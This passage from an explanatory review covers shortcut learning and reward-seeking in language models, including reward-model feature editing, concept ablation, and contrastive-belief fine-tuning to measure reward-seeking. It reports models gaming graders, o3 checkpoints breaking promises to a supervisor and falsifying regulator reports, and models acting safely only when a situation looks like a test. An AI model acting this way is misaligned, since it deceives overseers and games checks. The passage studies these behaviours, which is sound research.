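The simpler edit was a weak comparison, though. It subtracts the same vector from plain and Markdown responses, which in a linear model would change every score equally without affecting comparisons. In a real network, it can affect comparisons only through the nonlinear layers, and it may give plain text activations unlike those of any normal input. It also subtracts a difference several times if that difference persists from layer to layer. Two of the edited models chose the correct response in about 81% of Hard pairs but only 20% of Easy ones, so formatting still determined most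 of their answers, but in the opposite direction.

Projection, as in LEACE, would be a fairer alternative because it removes only as much of the direction as each response contains. Sun and colleagues did not test it. They also did not compare SteerRM with a reward model retrained to ignore formatting, so the experiment can't show whether post-hoc correction or retraining works better here. They tested the edited reward models only on fixed responses, and a language model trained against one of them could still raise its score by exploiting any remaining preference for formatting.

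Matched pairs seem important to the method because reward alone is a poor guide to what a feature represents. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. A small subset of its 16,384 features clearly separated the two groups. However, 99% of the high-reward attempts had a boxed final answer and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 69% and 453 words for the low-reward attempts. On new examples, a simple classifier based on words and phrases ranked a high-reward attempt above a low-reward one about 75% of the time. The SAE features may therefore mostly detect complete answers rather than good reasoning.

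### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines feature editing with retraining. Researchers first find directions in a language model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. They then project those directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, but not afterward, and leave the fine-tuning data unchanged.

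The timing could matter because, as in the numerical example, learning a shortcut s weakens the gradient for the core feature c, and a perfect correlation reduces it to zero. If s is unavailable during training, the network can't use it to reduce the loss, so the gradient for c keeps its full strength. Removing s after training would be too late if the network had never learned c. Removing it during training could work even when the correlation is perfect, if researchers can find the direction of s in other data.

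Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these answers about tenfold without making the model worse at its training task. Like SHIFT, it gets the extra information from interpreting the model's features instead of from disambiguating examples, so it depends on finding the right features.

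### When the grader becomes the goal

Formatting is a narrow cue that researchers can name and remove. A language model could also learn the much broader proxy goal of doing whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests for code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

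Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions that its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each occurring without the other. A game-playing agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it is not reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader to reason about. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, because it behaves as intended, though for the wrong reason.

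Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Tests that describe a grader in the prompt are also limited, because a capable model may recognise them as tests. GPT-5.5 recognised one such test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

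### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about their graders by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if some claim about the grader's preferences were true. The documents don't describe how AI models respond to those preferences, so the models can't simply copy a described behavior.

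A single new belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain way of writing loops and then starts to write them that way, it may have concluded that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims:

1. The first copy learns that the grader prefers feature f of the output and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite.
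2. The second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers subtract the second copy's rate of f from the first copy's.

The difference is positive if the model's outputs tend to match the grader's preference, negative if they tend to match the other party's, and zero if neither preference affects them. Each preference accounts for about 4,600 documents, so neither has an advantage in quantity.

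To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure always pointed to the party the model had learned to please. It also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that the measure changed much less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had not learned the hacking as deeply.

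The most worrying result concerns honesty. The o3 checkpoints had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that they could not finish the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| What the grader supposedly rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
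|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

A control experiment makes it less likely that the late checkpoint favored the grader more only because it had become more sensitive to the documents in general. The researchers set pairs of parties that did not include the grader against each other, using preferences about coding style. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the differences between those parties changed little during training, while the preference for the grader tended to grow.

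It is less clear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 may have differed in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show which part of o3's training mattered.

### Why more varied training may not help

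Varying the coin's position corrected the CoinRun agents because the new levels rewarded agents for collecting the coin. No equivalent levels exist for reward-seeking. Suppose c now stands for what the developers intend and s for what the grader rewards. The grader's verdict is the training signal, so s matches it perfectly in every environment. A method like IRM would therefore have no basis for rejecting s.

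Making the grader more accurate helps only up to a point, because even a grader that is always right rewards c and s equally, as does the judge in Friedl and colleagues' argument. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking.

More variety might even encourage it. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or does not. The more successful kind becomes more common, and practice in one environment can improve performance in others.

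To see how variety could matter, suppose a training run divides 10,000 steps equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 steps of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten steps if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can get practice in all 10,000 steps in both cases, if it carries over fully between environments.

In the simulations, a tendency to seek reward could still become dominant from a rarer start if training included enough environments. The number needed formed a roughly straight line when plotted against the tendency's initial probability on logarithmic scales. This result assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and transfers between environments at least as well as more specific skills. The model also assumes that skill gained without reasoning about reward does not help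 attempts that involve such reasoning, which the post calls unrealistic.

Replies to the post raise two objections. The first is that reasoning about the grader takes effort, so a model may do better by improving at the task instead. The second is that other things generalize besides reward-seeking, such as arithmetic. The second objection also applies to good habits. A model would also practice carefully following the user's intentions in all 10,000 steps, so variety alone does not favor reward-seeking over the intended goal. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where it earns more reward, for instance because graders reward something other than what the developers want.

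Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training setups. Whatever these measurements show about reward-seeking, varied data can still remove a narrow shortcut like running to the right. But it removes a proxy goal only if the data includes cases where pursuing that goal earns less reward.

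Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the tasks. During training, developers tell the model that an otherwise unwanted behavior is acceptable. If the model then cheats on a test, it is acting within its instructions, so rewarding the cheating does not also teach it to disobey. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. They consider inoculation prompting a partial remedy because it can still lead to undesirable generalization.

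### Do the corrections last?

A correction may also have to last through further training. In the numerical example, DFR changes the score to 2.197c, but retraining the last layer on the original data would return the weight on s to 2.944, because s still reduces the loss there. In the SHIFT experiment, the unwanted features stayed switched off during the refit, and the classifier did not go back to relying on gender. However, the refit changed only the linear classifier. If the whole language model had been trained, it might have learned another way to represent gender.

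The SteerRM experiments give some indirect evidence on how well an edit carries over to a changed model. The SAEs were trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B, yet they reconstructed activations well in the first ten layers of reward models that other developers had built from it. The errors were much larger in later layers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the further training, but they also report that the errors closely match those on the original model, which suggests that the SAEs themselves may be the cause. Either way, these SAEs might be of little use for editing more abstract properties that become clear only in later layers.

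Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they had found in one reward model and removed them from the other five. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose in all five, but average overall accuracy fell from 69.3% to 66.2%. When they selected features separately for each model, average overall accuracy was 69.6%. The transferred edit overcorrected one model, Tulu, which then did better when formatting was misleading (62.3%) than when it was helpful (54.2%). An edit may therefore need to be refitted after a model changes, even if the features it targets are still there.

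Further training could also counteract an edit. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the AI developer Anthropic about its model Claude Fable 5. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that feature editing can affect how a large language model responds to its grader. But if the edited model kept training on the same rewards, that training would favor changes that recover the lost reward, perhaps including a new way of representing the grader.

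*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests or manipulating an exposed score. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once learned. In some cases, the usual performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the problem.

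The evidence is more encouraging for training that rewards good behavior directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of this data into a broader training set improved behavior in dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training in a single domain also improved behavior in seemingly unrelated ones, and the resulting models were harder to steer towards harm.

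These results suggest that training can spread good traits widely as well as bad ones. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on such evaluations if it had learned that graders reward honesty. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed this. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of one of these models opposite beliefs about the grader and checking whether both remain truthful.
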